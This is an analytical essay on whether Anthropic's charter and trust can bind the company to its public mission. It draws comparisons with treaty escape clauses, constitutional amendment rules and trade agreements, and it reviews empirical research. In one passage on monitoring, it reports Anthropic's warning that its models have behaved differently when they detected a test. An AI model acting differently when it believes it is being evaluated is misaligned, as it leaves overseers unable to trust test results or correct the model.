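Shortly before Anthropic's public offering, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a similar concern among experts, that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. She wondered whether competition from permissive Chinese models would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails.

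Kreps also said that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely think their work is good for humanity and never ask the right questions about how to measure that. A company run by such people could then repeatedly excuse itself from its mission while they believed it was keeping to it.

Putting trustees in charge of the judgement helps only in part. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees, like the directors, can balance the mission, profits and other interests however they wish. A company can reward managers for higher profits, but "benefiting humanity" is too open-ended for it to reward trustees in the same way. The trustees' independence from shareholders removes one source of bias but doesn't give anyone a standard for telling whether they have judged well. Even trustees who judge well may not be able to act on their judgement. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the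 directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

Outsiders also need to know what a company is doing before they can dispute its judgement. Gadinis considers monitoring the least developed part of Anthropic's arrangements, and notes that insiders at Enron and FTX knew about those companies' failures well before the public did. Anthropic warns that its monitoring does not cover all its deployments, and that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test. But Gadinis expects the company to reveal a lot more now that investors in a public company will be asking questions.

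### When a shallow promise is worth having

Defenders of flexibility can reply that a modest promise that everyone keeps may do more good than an ambitious one that many break. Whether it does depends on what happens after a breach. In the emissions example, total emissions were 820 under the limit of 70, even though six countries broke it. If the limit had been 90 and every country had only just met it, the total would have been higher, at 900. But if the four compliant countries had responded to the breaches by abandoning the limit of 70, and all ten had gone back to 100, the total would have been 1,000, and the modest limit would have been the better choice.

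The tariff model that Downs and colleagues use partly supports the reply. In it, two governments that promise a 50% cut soon break their promise and end up with no cut, so they would do better to promise 37%. But Downs and colleagues think drafters should also try to improve enforcement, so that parties can keep deeper promises.

Their example is oil pollution from tankers. Between 1954 and 1978, international limits on discharges had little success. A new agreement then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. In the Mediterranean, by contrast, states reached agreement by dropping all meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution increased.

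Fried and Reiter's case studies of companies give the reply some support. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever responded by giving that company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, Altman returned, and all but one of the original directors left.

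In both cases investors had no kill switch, and the guardians got the opposite of what they wanted. These are only two cases, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had worked quietly for about twenty years. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, both cases resemble what happens in Rosendorff and Milner's model when the escape cost is too high, because the people the lock was meant to restrain found a way around it.

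For the reply to work for Anthropic, the trust must change the company's conduct at least a little. The founders' letter in the company's prospectus describes how it held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". But cautious founders might have done the same without a trust. A safeguard that the founders or investors at first opposed and the trustees insisted on would be better evidence.

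## The view that a company charter is too unlike a treaty

Defenders and sceptics of escape clauses disagree about how much a party should have to give up when it uses one, but both assume that whoever received the promise can enforce this. When the United States withdrew its concession on fur felt hats, Czechoslovakia stood to lose sales, knew which government was responsible, and could suspend concessions of its own. If a company weakens its public mission, the people it promised to benefit may never hear about it. They usually have no vote on the change and receive no compensation, and most of them have given the company nothing they could take back.

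The public also has no reason to be forgiving. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments tolerate a partner's escape because they may want to use the same clause themselves one day. The public has made Anthropic no promises it might later need to suspend. If it tolerates a weaker mission, it probably does so because it has no means of objecting.

### Who would pay the fee

In the worked example, a party under pressure would pay up to 7.56 to preserve the treaty, because its partner would otherwise stop cooperating. A company has no such partner. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, so that a company gains 2 by setting a safeguard aside in an ordinary year and 12 in the one year in ten when it is under pressure. Its charter requires it to pay a fee into a public fund each time. If nobody does anything when it skips the fee, it will never pay.

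Now suppose that outsiders respond to an open breach by permanently withdrawing business, labour or funding worth L a year to the company. The fee has to be at least 2, or the company will set the safeguard aside in ordinary years too. With a fee of 2, a company that keeps to the arrangement gains 10 in one year out of ten, or an average of 1 a year. A company that breaks it can ignore the safeguard every year, which brings in an average of 3 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12), minus L. Breaking the arrangement therefore costs L − 2 a year from the next year onwards. At a discount factor of 0.8 that is worth 4 × (L − 2) today, and the company will pay the fee only if

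4 × (L − 2) ≥ 2, which means L ≥ 2.5.

To deter cheating, outsiders would have to take away more each year than the company gains from cheating in an ordinary year, and the company would have to believe that they would continue. Two governments can easily make this kind of threat because each punishes the other by raising a tariff that its own industries wanted anyway, but customers who boycott an AI company have to give up a product they like.

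Even if outsiders could keep up the threat, the people who can amend the charter could vote to remove the fee.

### Six differences

The table compares a company charter with a trade agreement that has an escape clause like Article XIX.

| Point | Trade agreement | Company charter |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Governments that have each made and received promises | The company and its stockholders, with the public as a beneficiary at most |
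| Reciprocity | Partners can suspend concessions of similar value | The public has made no concession that it could suspend |
| Who judges | Other governments can dispute the claim | Directors and stockholders vote, and need not prove an emergency |
| Who pays | The government that escapes, through compensation or lost exports | Nobody, apart from the effort of winning the vote |
| Whether the change is temporary | The suspension has a time limit | The change lasts until another vote reverses it |
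| Who can restore the obligation | It returns when the suspension ends, and partners can press for this | The directors and stockholders who removed it |

Anthropic has already changed the wording of its purpose once. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a charter document from 2021 that commits the company to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. The new wording may be no weaker, and may even be better. But anyone outside the company who preferred the old wording had no vote on the change and could not reverse it.

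The comparison leaves out the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created partly to fill this gap. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter before the public offering did not allow anyone to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Trustees who can refuse consent are more like a treaty partner than the public is. However, loops could not find the stockholders' failsafe in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Governments that sign a treaty can read the terms on which their partners may leave. The trustees also cannot cut off trade, as a government can, and stockholders could use the failsafe to take away the powers the trustees do have.

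Some treaties also lack a counterparty with much to lose. When a government suspends a human-rights obligation, it mostly harms people in its own country, and the other signatories lose little. So the objection is strongest against a comparison with trade agreements, where most of the formal models come from. A human-rights treaty is a closer match for a charter, but nobody has an obvious reason to demand a fee when a government suspends an obligation under one.

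### What outsiders can withhold

The public as a whole may be unable to retaliate, but several smaller groups have something the company needs. They could supply the L in the calculation above if they were willing to use their power for the mission.

Investors can withhold money. Anthropic is likely to spend its first years as a listed company asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Some of its backers are also suppliers. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and helps finance its purchase, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Google bought about $10 billion, and Anthropic can still ask Google for another $10 billion, subject to conditions. A supplier of equipment or credit has real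 power over a company that needs both, but the supplier also earns more if the company grows quickly.

Ordinary stockholders have less power. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, and Zinner points out that later trading between investors does not change what it raised. An unhappy stockholder can sell, which may lower the price and make the next round of fundraising harder. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the filing created five classes of common stock and that only one was for sale.

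So far there is little sign that investors penalize companies for weakening their commitments. The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 after the company replaced numerical thresholds with vaguer ones. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause, and in the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Nobody can check whether its valuation would have risen even faster if it had kept the commitment, but a penalty too small to notice amid that growth would hardly deter anyone.

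Employees can withhold their work, and they often know about a decision long before outsiders do. OpenAI's staff used this power to force Altman's return in 2023, but they used it against the board that was supposed to protect the mission. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's employees and founders can together overrule the trust, its employees can resign in protest but also hold some of the votes that the lock is supposed to guard against.

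Customers can leave, but paying for a subscription gives them no control over the company (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The banks and insurers among Anthropic's clients want reliable models, so they might well leave if Anthropic dropped a safeguard that protected them, but they have less reason to leave over one that protects strangers. Some customers want fewer safeguards. In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to end a $200 million contract unless Anthropic removed restrictions on military uses of Claude.

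Regulators can refuse permission or impose a penalty without giving up a product they want, and they don't have to persuade thousands of others to act with them. They are probably the best substitute for a treaty partner where the law gives them a role, though they too answer to governments whose priorities change.

### Agreements between rival companies

Two competing laboratories are much more like treaty partners than a company and the public are. If both promise to delay dangerous models and one releases early, the other loses customers and can respond by releasing its own. Each may also later need relief from the promise, so each has a reason to tolerate a rival's escape if the rival gives something up in return. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will carry out some of its commitments only if the whole industry does. Those commitments would be a natural place for a real escape clause.

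Such an agreement would still leave out the public. In the worked example, the two fees cancel if both parties escape in the same period. This does not matter much for trading governments, because they also bear most of the harm. But if two laboratories drop their safeguards in the same month, neither pays anything on balance, even though this is when the public faces the most danger.

Retaliation between laboratories can also harm outsiders. A government that answers a tariff with a tariff mostly hurts the two economies involved, but a laboratory that answers a reckless release with one of its own adds to the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce. Rivals would therefore do better to punish each other by demanding payment, or by withholding benefits whose loss would not harm outsiders, such as shared research or computing capacity.

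### National constitutions as a closer comparison

A national constitution, like a company charter, binds people who can amend it, and the citizens it protects have not traded concessions with the government as states do when they negotiate tariffs. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, accept earlier theorists' view that a constitution is not a contract, because no outside guarantor will enforce it against a determined leader. It holds if enough citizens or members of the elite resist a violation together. Anyone who resists alone will probably fail and suffer for it, so people need to expect others to join them. A written text helps by defining what counts as a violation.

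A charter might help a company's employees, customers and investors in the same way. An engineer who would never resign alone might do so if the company had clearly broken a specific term of its charter and a thousand colleagues could see it. A promise to benefit humanity in the long term is too vague for a breach to be that clear.

Elkins and colleagues tried to identify every constitution adopted by an independent state between 1789 and 2006. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force. They counted a change as an amendment if it followed the constitution's own procedure, and otherwise as a replacement. They estimate that half of all constitutions end within 18 years and only 19% last 50.

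In their theory, the main threat is a leader who finds a constitutional limit inconvenient. The leader can obey it, change it by amendment or through a friendly court, or get rid of the constitution. Term limits provide examples of all three. Mexico's presidents have kept to a single term under the constitution of 1917. More recently, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that let them run again. In 1937 Getúlio Vargas voided and replaced Brazil's constitution, which would have prevented his re-election the following year. The theory predicts that more leaders will choose amendment over replacement if amendment is easy.

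To test this, Elkins and colleagues measured how easy each constitution was to amend. They first estimated how features of the amendment procedure, such as the majority required and the number of bodies that had to agree, affected the chance of an amendment in a given year. They then predicted that chance from the procedure alone, holding political and social conditions at their averages. They used this measure instead of a count of amendments because political upheaval can cause both amendments and replacements. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching its fiftieth year, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

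The study's support for revisable mission locks is weaker than it looks, because it counts a constitution as surviving even if an amendment removes the limit that mattered. The constitutions of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia counted as surviving when their presidents escaped the term limits. Easily amended constitutions may therefore last longer partly because changes that would otherwise count as replacements are recorded as amendments. That can't be the whole explanation, because amendments usually change much less than replacements do. Across 92 features of the texts, the correlation between constitutions before and after a year of amendments was 0.98, compared with 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement. But an amendment to a mission lock could change little of the text and still change the company's purpose.

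Norway's constitution shows that a flexible document can last. It dates from 1814, and only 14 of the more than 900 constitutions written since 1789 have reached the age of 100, according to *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014). Norwegians have amended theirs 316 times, including to extend the vote from property holders and civil servants to all adults. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in parliament, with a general election between the proposal and the vote, and it may not contradict the constitution's "spirit".

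A company could copy the delay by requiring two votes a year or more apart. But the same stockholders would simply vote twice, whereas in Norway the people whom the constitution protects elect the parliament that takes the final vote. Even in a democracy, the delay may offer little protection. Greece also requires an election between the two stages of an amendment, but Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, note that Greek voters normally choose a party for other reasons and pay little attention to the proposed amendment. They consider distrust between the parties the greater obstacle to change in Greece.

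### The dispute over measuring amendment difficulty

Elkins and colleagues developed their work into a book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), and two of the three later came to doubt the measure behind its best-known finding. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that the formal amendment rule predicted constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They had no surveys of those attitudes, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution as a substitute. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, also note that measures of how hard a constitution is to amend often fail to correlate with amendment rates, or correlate in the wrong direction.

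Contiades and Fotiadou agree that culture matters but doubt that anyone can reduce it to a number. Britain has no single entrenched document, yet its politicians hold back from changing constitutional arrangements that a simple majority could alter. A count of past amendments does little to explain this restraint. If the same is true of companies, a lock with a low amendment threshold could last for decades under founders and staff who believe in it, then fail quickly under their successors.

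Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, argues that formal rules matter and that a country's past amendment rate does not measure culture. If a country's earlier rate helps to predict its later one, a statistical analysis will overstate the effect of the past rate and understate the effect of the rules. He also criticises the 2009 book for measuring the difficulty of amendment partly by how often countries amend their constitutions.

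Tsebelis built a new index of how hard constitutions are to amend in 94 democracies, based on all the actors who must agree to an amendment and the majorities they need. He also weighted amendments by importance, so that a technical correction counted less than a change in the system of government. Countries with rigid rules made few significant amendments. The number varied widely among countries with flexible rules, because an easy procedure permits change but doesn't create demand for it.

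This finding concerns amendments, not how long constitutions last, so it does not support the figures of 70% and 13%. But it suggests that the voting thresholds in a company's charter matter. A high threshold should prevent most major changes to the mission, while with a low one the outcome depends on who holds the votes and what they want.

Easy amendment is also less useful to a company than to a state. Elkins and colleagues argue that an easy amendment procedure saves a constitution by giving an ambitious leader a lawful alternative to discarding it. Vargas could discard his because no court was strong enough to stop him. A chief executive who ignored the charter would face a Delaware court if someone with the right to sue did so. At a company, easy amendment is therefore useful mainly for preventing a lawful move to a new company.

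## Whether flexibility brings in more members and deeper promises

If defenders of escape clauses are right, governments should join a treaty more readily, and promise more in it, when they know they can suspend their promises later. Trade agreements are the best place to check this because there are hundreds of them, tariffs are easy to measure, and trading partners can punish one another much as they do in the models. If flexibility doesn't help there, it is unlikely to help a company that answers to a public with few ways to punish it.

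### Antidumping laws and the WTO

Governments that want relief from their tariff promises seldom use Article XIX and more often turn to antidumping duties. These are extra charges on imports sold at unfairly low prices, such as less than the exporter charges at home. Governments opened more than 2,900 antidumping investigations between 1995 and 2006, about nine times as many as under the rules on subsidies and safeguards.

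WTO rules let every member impose antidumping duties, but a government can do so only if it has a domestic law and a procedure for investigating complaints. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt 2008) treats having this domestic mechanism as a sign that a state can actually use the escape clause. The paper can therefore compare states under the same international rules, so differences between treaties can't explain its results.

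They looked at whether states joined the WTO, how low a tariff ceiling they promised, and what tariffs they then charged. After correcting for how states come to have these mechanisms, they found that states with one were significantly more likely to join, and that those states also accepted lower ceilings and charged lower tariffs. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation, though the difference could still be small.

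The result on tariffs charged is the hardest for sceptics to dismiss, because a lower tariff makes imports cheaper, whereas a government can lower a tariff ceiling it was already well below without changing what it charges. However, ordinary tariff figures leave out antidumping duties. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, acknowledges the critics' complaint that what looks like a deeper concession may only be a shift from tariffs to less visible barriers. Suppose a government cuts its steel tariff from 20% to 10% and then puts a 15% antidumping duty on its two largest foreign suppliers. Its tariff has halved, but those suppliers now pay 25% instead of 20%.

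Some substitution of this kind happens. After the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, the European Union was more likely to open antidumping investigations into products on which it had cut its tariff ceiling. The effect was small, which suggests new duties replaced only part of the protection European industries had lost.

### Governments that choose their own escape

A government decides whether to pass an antidumping law, and whatever leads it to pass one may also affect its tariffs. Suppose that out of 100 countries, 50 have governments that are keen on trade and charge tariffs of 10%, and 50 have governments that are wary of trade and charge 30%. Antidumping laws have no effect on these tariffs. But 40 of the keen governments have passed such a law, perhaps because they take part in more trade negotiations, and only 10 of the wary ones have.

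| Group | Keen governments | Wary governments | Average tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an antidumping law | 40 | 10 | 14% |
| Without one | 10 | 40 | 26% |

A simple comparison of average tariffs can mislead in either direction. Countries with the law charge tariffs 12 points lower on average, although the law has no effect. If it were mostly the wary governments that passed the law, because their industries demanded protection, the averages would swap and the law would seem to raise tariffs.

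Causation can also run the other way. Past trade liberalisation makes a country substantially more likely to adopt an antidumping law, presumably because industries that have lost their tariffs look for other protection. Kucik and Reinhardt themselves found that states joining the WTO were more likely to set up an antidumping mechanism. Some governments may therefore have adopted an escape clause because they had already committed themselves, which is the reverse of what the theory claims.

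Kucik and Reinhardt built these possibilities into their statistical model, which earlier work had not done. Such corrections estimate how likely each state was to adopt a mechanism, then use that to estimate how much adopters would have differed from other states even without it. They are most convincing when some factor affects adoption but has no other connection with the outcome, and such factors are hard to find. For example, countries with large chemicals industries and heavy steel imports are more likely to adopt antidumping laws. But chemical and steel companies also lobby over tariffs directly, so a researcher who relied on those facts would confuse the effect of the lobbying with the effect of the laws.

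A better test would use a change in access to the escape that governments had not chosen, such as a court decision that unexpectedly disabled antidumping laws in some countries but not others. Without such a test, Kucik and Reinhardt's study is good evidence that flexibility and commitment go together, even after a serious attempt to allow for selection, but weaker evidence of how much a given amount of flexibility would increase commitment.

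### How common ways out are

Barbara Koremenos avoided another kind of selection bias, that of studying only famous treaties, by drawing a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, the official register of international agreements. Her sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), she reports that 19% of the agreements have an escape clause and 70% have a withdrawal clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no limit on their duration.

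States rarely sign agreements with no way out, as one would expect if they insisted on having one. The figures also suggest that withdrawal matters far more in practice than the temporary suspension that most of the formal models describe. But 13 rigid treaties are too small a comparison group to show whether rigidity keeps members away, and the register doesn't include treaties that states refused to sign because they were too rigid.

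The kind of flexibility varies widely by subject. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, Koremenos reports that more than 80% of economic agreements have a fixed duration, compared with just over half of environmental ones. States had attached reservations to 32% of the human-rights agreements by the time they took effect, but to only 1% of the economic ones. Koremenos takes this as a sign that states fit the clauses to the problem. Her earlier *Contracting around International Uncertainty* supports this reading by linking fixed durations to both uncertainty and states' aversion to risk.

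However, the more carefully drafters choose which treaties get an escape clause, the harder it is to tell from the results whether the clauses help. If drafters add them mainly to treaties under strain, flexible treaties could break down more often than rigid ones even if the clause helped every treaty that had one.

The evidence is better for one step in the argument, that an agreement is easier to reach if it can end. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) used a random sample of agreements to test Fearon's point that governments bargain harder over lasting terms. Agreements without a fixed duration took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were short-term for other reasons. A difference this large is consistent with Fearon's account, though permanent agreements may simply deal with harder subjects. Founders and investors also face bargaining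 delays when they negotiate a charter.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, divided export quotas among producing countries whose prospects were changing. Countries that expected their output to grow would have found a permanent division hard to accept. But the agreement had a limited duration and could be renegotiated, and its members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. At any one time, a country only had to prefer the quotas for the next few years to having no agreement.

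The evidence is mixed on whether deep agreements must have few members. Downs and colleagues suggested that a deep agreement might need to keep out states that would often defect. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the GATT and the WTO, reports that in the sample Koremenos used in 2005, agreements that demanded more on paper also tended to start with more members. This counts against the idea that drafters must always choose between depth and a large membership. It doesn't refute Downs and colleagues, because what an agreement demands on paper may differ from what its members do.

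### Depth and flexibility in 587 trade agreements

*The politics of trade agreement design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) uses a dataset of 587 preferential trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. In these agreements, a group of countries open their markets to each other further than to everyone else. Countries negotiating a preferential agreement choose its depth and its escape clauses together, whereas a new WTO member has to accept an existing structure. Preferential agreements therefore show more directly which combinations governments want.

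The researchers measured depth by counting how many of 48 provisions each agreement contained, on subjects such as services, foreign investment, patents and product standards. They measured flexibility in two ways. They counted four kinds of escape clause, which allow safeguards, antidumping duties, duties against foreign subsidies, and suspension during a balance-of-payments crisis, and they recorded how many years an agreement gave its members to phase out tariffs.

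Deeper agreements were more flexible on both measures. After allowing for the members' wealth, size, trade and political systems, Baccini and colleagues estimated that the probability of having all four escape clauses is 63 percentage points higher for the deepest agreement than for the shallowest, and that the phase-out period is about eight years longer. The relationship held when they allowed for agreements becoming both deeper and more flexible over time. It also held when they used another researcher's measurements, which covered about half as many agreements. That second check is the closest thing here to a replication.

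A weakness of their depth measure is that it counts topics and provisions, not how far states changed their conduct. Some of the 48 items are only references to existing WTO agreements, and none measures how far tariffs fell. Long, detailed agreements are likely to contain more provisions of every kind, including escape clauses, so part of the correlation may reflect only how thorough the drafters were. Excluding the 147 agreements with a depth of zero didn't change the main results, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

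Shallow agreements between democracies had an average of 2.88 of the four escape clauses, compared with 1.95 for other shallow agreements. In deep agreements the averages were almost the same, at 3.57 and 3.64. Baccini and colleagues argue that raising a tariff openly taxes consumers, so democratic governments prefer to protect industries through antidumping duties and similar measures that voters are less likely to notice. They therefore want escape clauses even when they have promised little. This fits the sceptics' suspicion that governments sometimes want flexibility for its own sake and get no extra depth in return.

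The number of countries in an agreement had no clear relationship with its flexibility, so the data do not support the conjecture by Koremenos and colleagues that flexibility decreases as membership grows.

### Which comes first

Baccini and colleagues describe two ways depth and flexibility could be linked. Governments may be willing to make deep promises only because they have a way out, as the defenders say. Or governments may decide on a deep agreement first, and industries that expect to lose from it then lobby for escape clauses. The researchers think the second is more likely for preferential agreements, though they did not test this, because governments usually announce how ambitious an agreement will be long before they negotiate the escape clauses.

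The order of negotiation doesn't settle whether the escape clause made a deeper agreement possible. A government might announce an ambitious agreement because it expects to get a clause later, as someone might agree to buy a house on the assumption that insurance will be available. And if the threatened industries are strong enough to block the agreement unless they get the clause, the clause is necessary for the depth even though it came second. The defenders' argument would be seriously weakened if the government would have gone just as deep without the clause and the industries could not have stopped it.

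*Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements* (Johns 2014) uses a formal model to show why depth and flexibility should appear together. In the model, greater depth makes members less likely to comply fully, while greater rigidity makes them more likely to, but both make an agreement less stable. An agreement that is both very deep and very rigid is therefore likely to break down, so governments making a deep agreement will want it to be flexible, and can accept rigidity only when they promise little.

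In the same model, rigidity can lower tariffs as long as the state doesn't defect. So adding flexibility to a treaty that would have survived without it could make its members less cooperative, even though deep treaties are generally flexible. For someone drafting a mission lock, whether the lock would collapse without an escape clause matters more than the correlation between depth and flexibility across treaties.

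Kucik's dissertation includes two treaties of nearly equal depth. In 1998 Turkey signed trade agreements with Slovakia and with Hungary, each of which abolished all tariffs on industrial goods within three years. The agreement with Slovakia limited the use of all the most common escape measures, including their size and duration. The agreement with Hungary had rules for only two kinds of escape and left the members free to use the others, subject to their WTO obligations.

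Kucik traces the difference to domestic industries. Hungary's producers faced $64 million of net imports from Turkey that year and Slovakia's only $20 million, so Hungarian firms had more reason to want protection. Hungary also had the larger economy, which gave it more bargaining power. The case shows that equally deep agreements need not be equally flexible. But two treaties are too few to tell whether the defenders are right, since Hungary had more to fear and might have refused to abolish its tariffs so quickly under Slovakia's terms.

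### Conditions on the way out

Governments seem to share the sceptics' concern about easy exits. Baccini and colleagues counted six kinds of restriction on escape clauses, which they call "flexibility strings". One example is a rule that members may use safeguards only while they are phasing out tariffs. Agreements with more escape clauses had more of these restrictions. Going from no escape clauses to all four reduced the estimated probability of having no restrictions by 83 percentage points, after controlling for depth. Some of this is inevitable, because an agreement with no escape clauses has nothing to restrict, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those agreements.

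*Does Institutional Design Matter?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff 2016) examines how the restrictions affect trade itself. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from features such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, to estimate how much more the members of an agreement trade than those features predict. Measuring trade itself partly answers the complaint about hidden barriers, because an antidumping duty that keeps goods out reduces measured trade even if the official tariff is zero.

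Agreements with unrestricted escape clauses increased trade less than agreements with no escape clause. Agreements that placed some restrictions on escape increased trade more than either, but beyond a certain point, further restrictions reduced trade again. The worked example roughly follows this pattern, since a fee of 1 was useless and a fee of 9 was no better than a rigid treaty.

These governments also chose their own clauses, so selection could still affect the result. For example, governments that expect to trade a lot might write stricter rules. That would explain why trade rises with the number of restrictions. It wouldn't easily explain why trade falls again at the highest numbers, though selection alone could still produce this hump-shaped result.

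Bearce and colleagues also concluded that most agreements would have increased trade more with tighter limits on escape. Governments apparently tend to make their own escape clauses too easy to use. Industries that want protection are present when governments negotiate the terms. Similarly, founders and investors are present when lawyers draft a company's charter, but the public is not.

### Public benefit corporations before and after 2020

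Adopting public benefit status is the nearest thing in company law to joining a treaty. In July 2020, Delaware made it easier for an existing company to adopt the status or give it up, reducing the vote required for either from two-thirds of its shares to a simple majority. The state also abolished the right of shareholders who opposed a conversion to have the company buy them out at a price set by a court.

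More public companies had the status afterwards. Laureate Education, which runs universities, listed in 2017 and for three years was almost the only public company that had it. By the end of 2021, at least six more did. The insurer Lemonade, the egg producer Vital Farms, the online-course company Coursera, the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the shoemaker Allbirds all went public as benefit corporations, and Veeva Systems, a software company that was already public, converted.

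This evidence is only suggestive. Lemonade had become a benefit corporation years earlier, and it listed about two weeks before the law changed. Interest rates were close to zero, and 2020 and 2021 were exceptional years for new listings of every kind, so the number of listed benefit corporations would probably have risen under the old rules too. Investors were also putting large sums into funds that promised to consider social and environmental effects. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, had declared that companies should serve employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders.

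Even without those changes, the figures could not separate the effect of easier exit from that of easier entry, because Delaware introduced both on the same day. Veeva may have converted because it could leave more easily, or because it needed fewer votes to join.

New companies would provide a better test of whether easier exit leads more companies to choose public benefit status. Their founders don't need a shareholder vote to choose it, so easier entry makes no difference to them, but easier exit might. If the share of new Delaware companies choosing the status jumped after July 2020, with no similar jump in states that kept their old rules, easier exit would be a plausible cause. Anthropic's founders chose the status in 2021, when a simple majority could already reverse the choice, but nobody can tell from one company whether a two-thirds rule would have put them off.

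Public benefit status can't show whether flexibility leads to deeper promises, because Delaware law imposes the same loose duty on every company that adopts it. Mission locks vary more in depth, but the three that Fried and Reiter identified are too few for statistics, so negotiating records would be more useful. If an early draft of Anthropic's trust had no failsafe, and investors agreed to let trustees elect a majority of directors only after lawyers added one, that would be direct evidence that the failsafe had made a deeper promise possible. If investors had already agreed to the majority and later asked for the failsafe, the case would look much more like that of industries lobbying for an escape from a treaty they could not have blocked.

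## How states have used escape clauses and withdrawal rights

A legal way out can persuade states to join an agreement, but it can also ruin the agreement if members use it whenever they like. In the formal models, a well-chosen penalty for using it prevents this. Governments largely stopped bearing such a penalty in the 1970s, yet most have used their legal ways out far less than they could. When they wanted relief, they often found a less burdensome way to get it than the escape clause.

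### From paying to explaining

A government that used Article XIX had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept their retaliation. The WTO's guide to the GATT counts only 20 cases up to 1987 in which compensation was agreed or offered. Ten were in the 1950s and eight in the 1960s, but there was only one in the 1970s and one from 1980 to 1987. Governments had used the article roughly 130 times by then, so about one use in seven led to an offer.

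The type of trade barrier may explain some of the decline in compensation. Governments usually offered compensation when they raised a tariff, but they were turning to quotas and other non-tariff measures, which grew from 20% of Article XIX actions in the 1950s to 70% in the 1970s. Tariffs again made up about half of the actions in the 1980s, yet compensation did not come back. Another reason, according to the economist Chad Bown in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* (2002), is that the two sides often struggled to find a further tariff cut that both wanted.

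As compensation declined, exporters turned more often to retaliation, which led to disputes over how much was justified. In 1982 the European Community proposed to retaliate against Australian restrictions on cars and footwear. Australia accepted the Community's right to respond but objected that the Community had measured its losses on cars against a single unusual year and wanted open-ended penalties for a footwear restriction that had already ended. Retaliation was a weaker option for poorer countries, and GATT members acknowledged that some members could retaliate more effectively than others.

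Krzysztof Pelc argues in *Seeking Escape* (2009) that a duty to justify the escape replaced compensation. A government has to show that exceptional circumstances have hurt its industry. In principle, this requirement is better than a fee at separating governments in real trouble from those with poor excuses. Some governments in real trouble would find a fee too expensive, while a rich government with a poor excuse could pay it. Requiring justification avoids both problems, provided that someone can check the facts and is willing to reject a bad claim.

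GATT reviewers gave the United States the benefit of the doubt in the fur felt hats case. WTO judges have been stricter. The United States imposed safeguards on steel in 2002, lost the case that followed, and withdrew them in December 2003, when the European Union was about to put tariffs on American goods. The duty to justify the safeguards seems to have worked in that case, but it was backed by the threat of retaliation.

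Pelc's *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016) describes the purpose of escape-clause rules as identifying real necessity and stopping its effects from spreading. In Pelc's view, these rules can make a government notify others that it is in trouble and report what it has done, but they can do little to control its conduct while the trouble lasts.

An AI company could adopt a duty to justify using an escape clause more easily than a fee for using it, because a fee requires a partner to receive the payment. The duty would still require a reviewer outside the company with the power to reject the justification.

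### The cheapest exit

Governments used the escape clause in Article XIX only 18 times between 1987 and 1994. Over the same years, Bown reports, they opened 1,586 antidumping investigations and imposed more than 700 antidumping measures, almost forty for every use of the escape clause. Looking only at the escape clause would therefore have given the false impression that governments found their tariff promises easy to keep.

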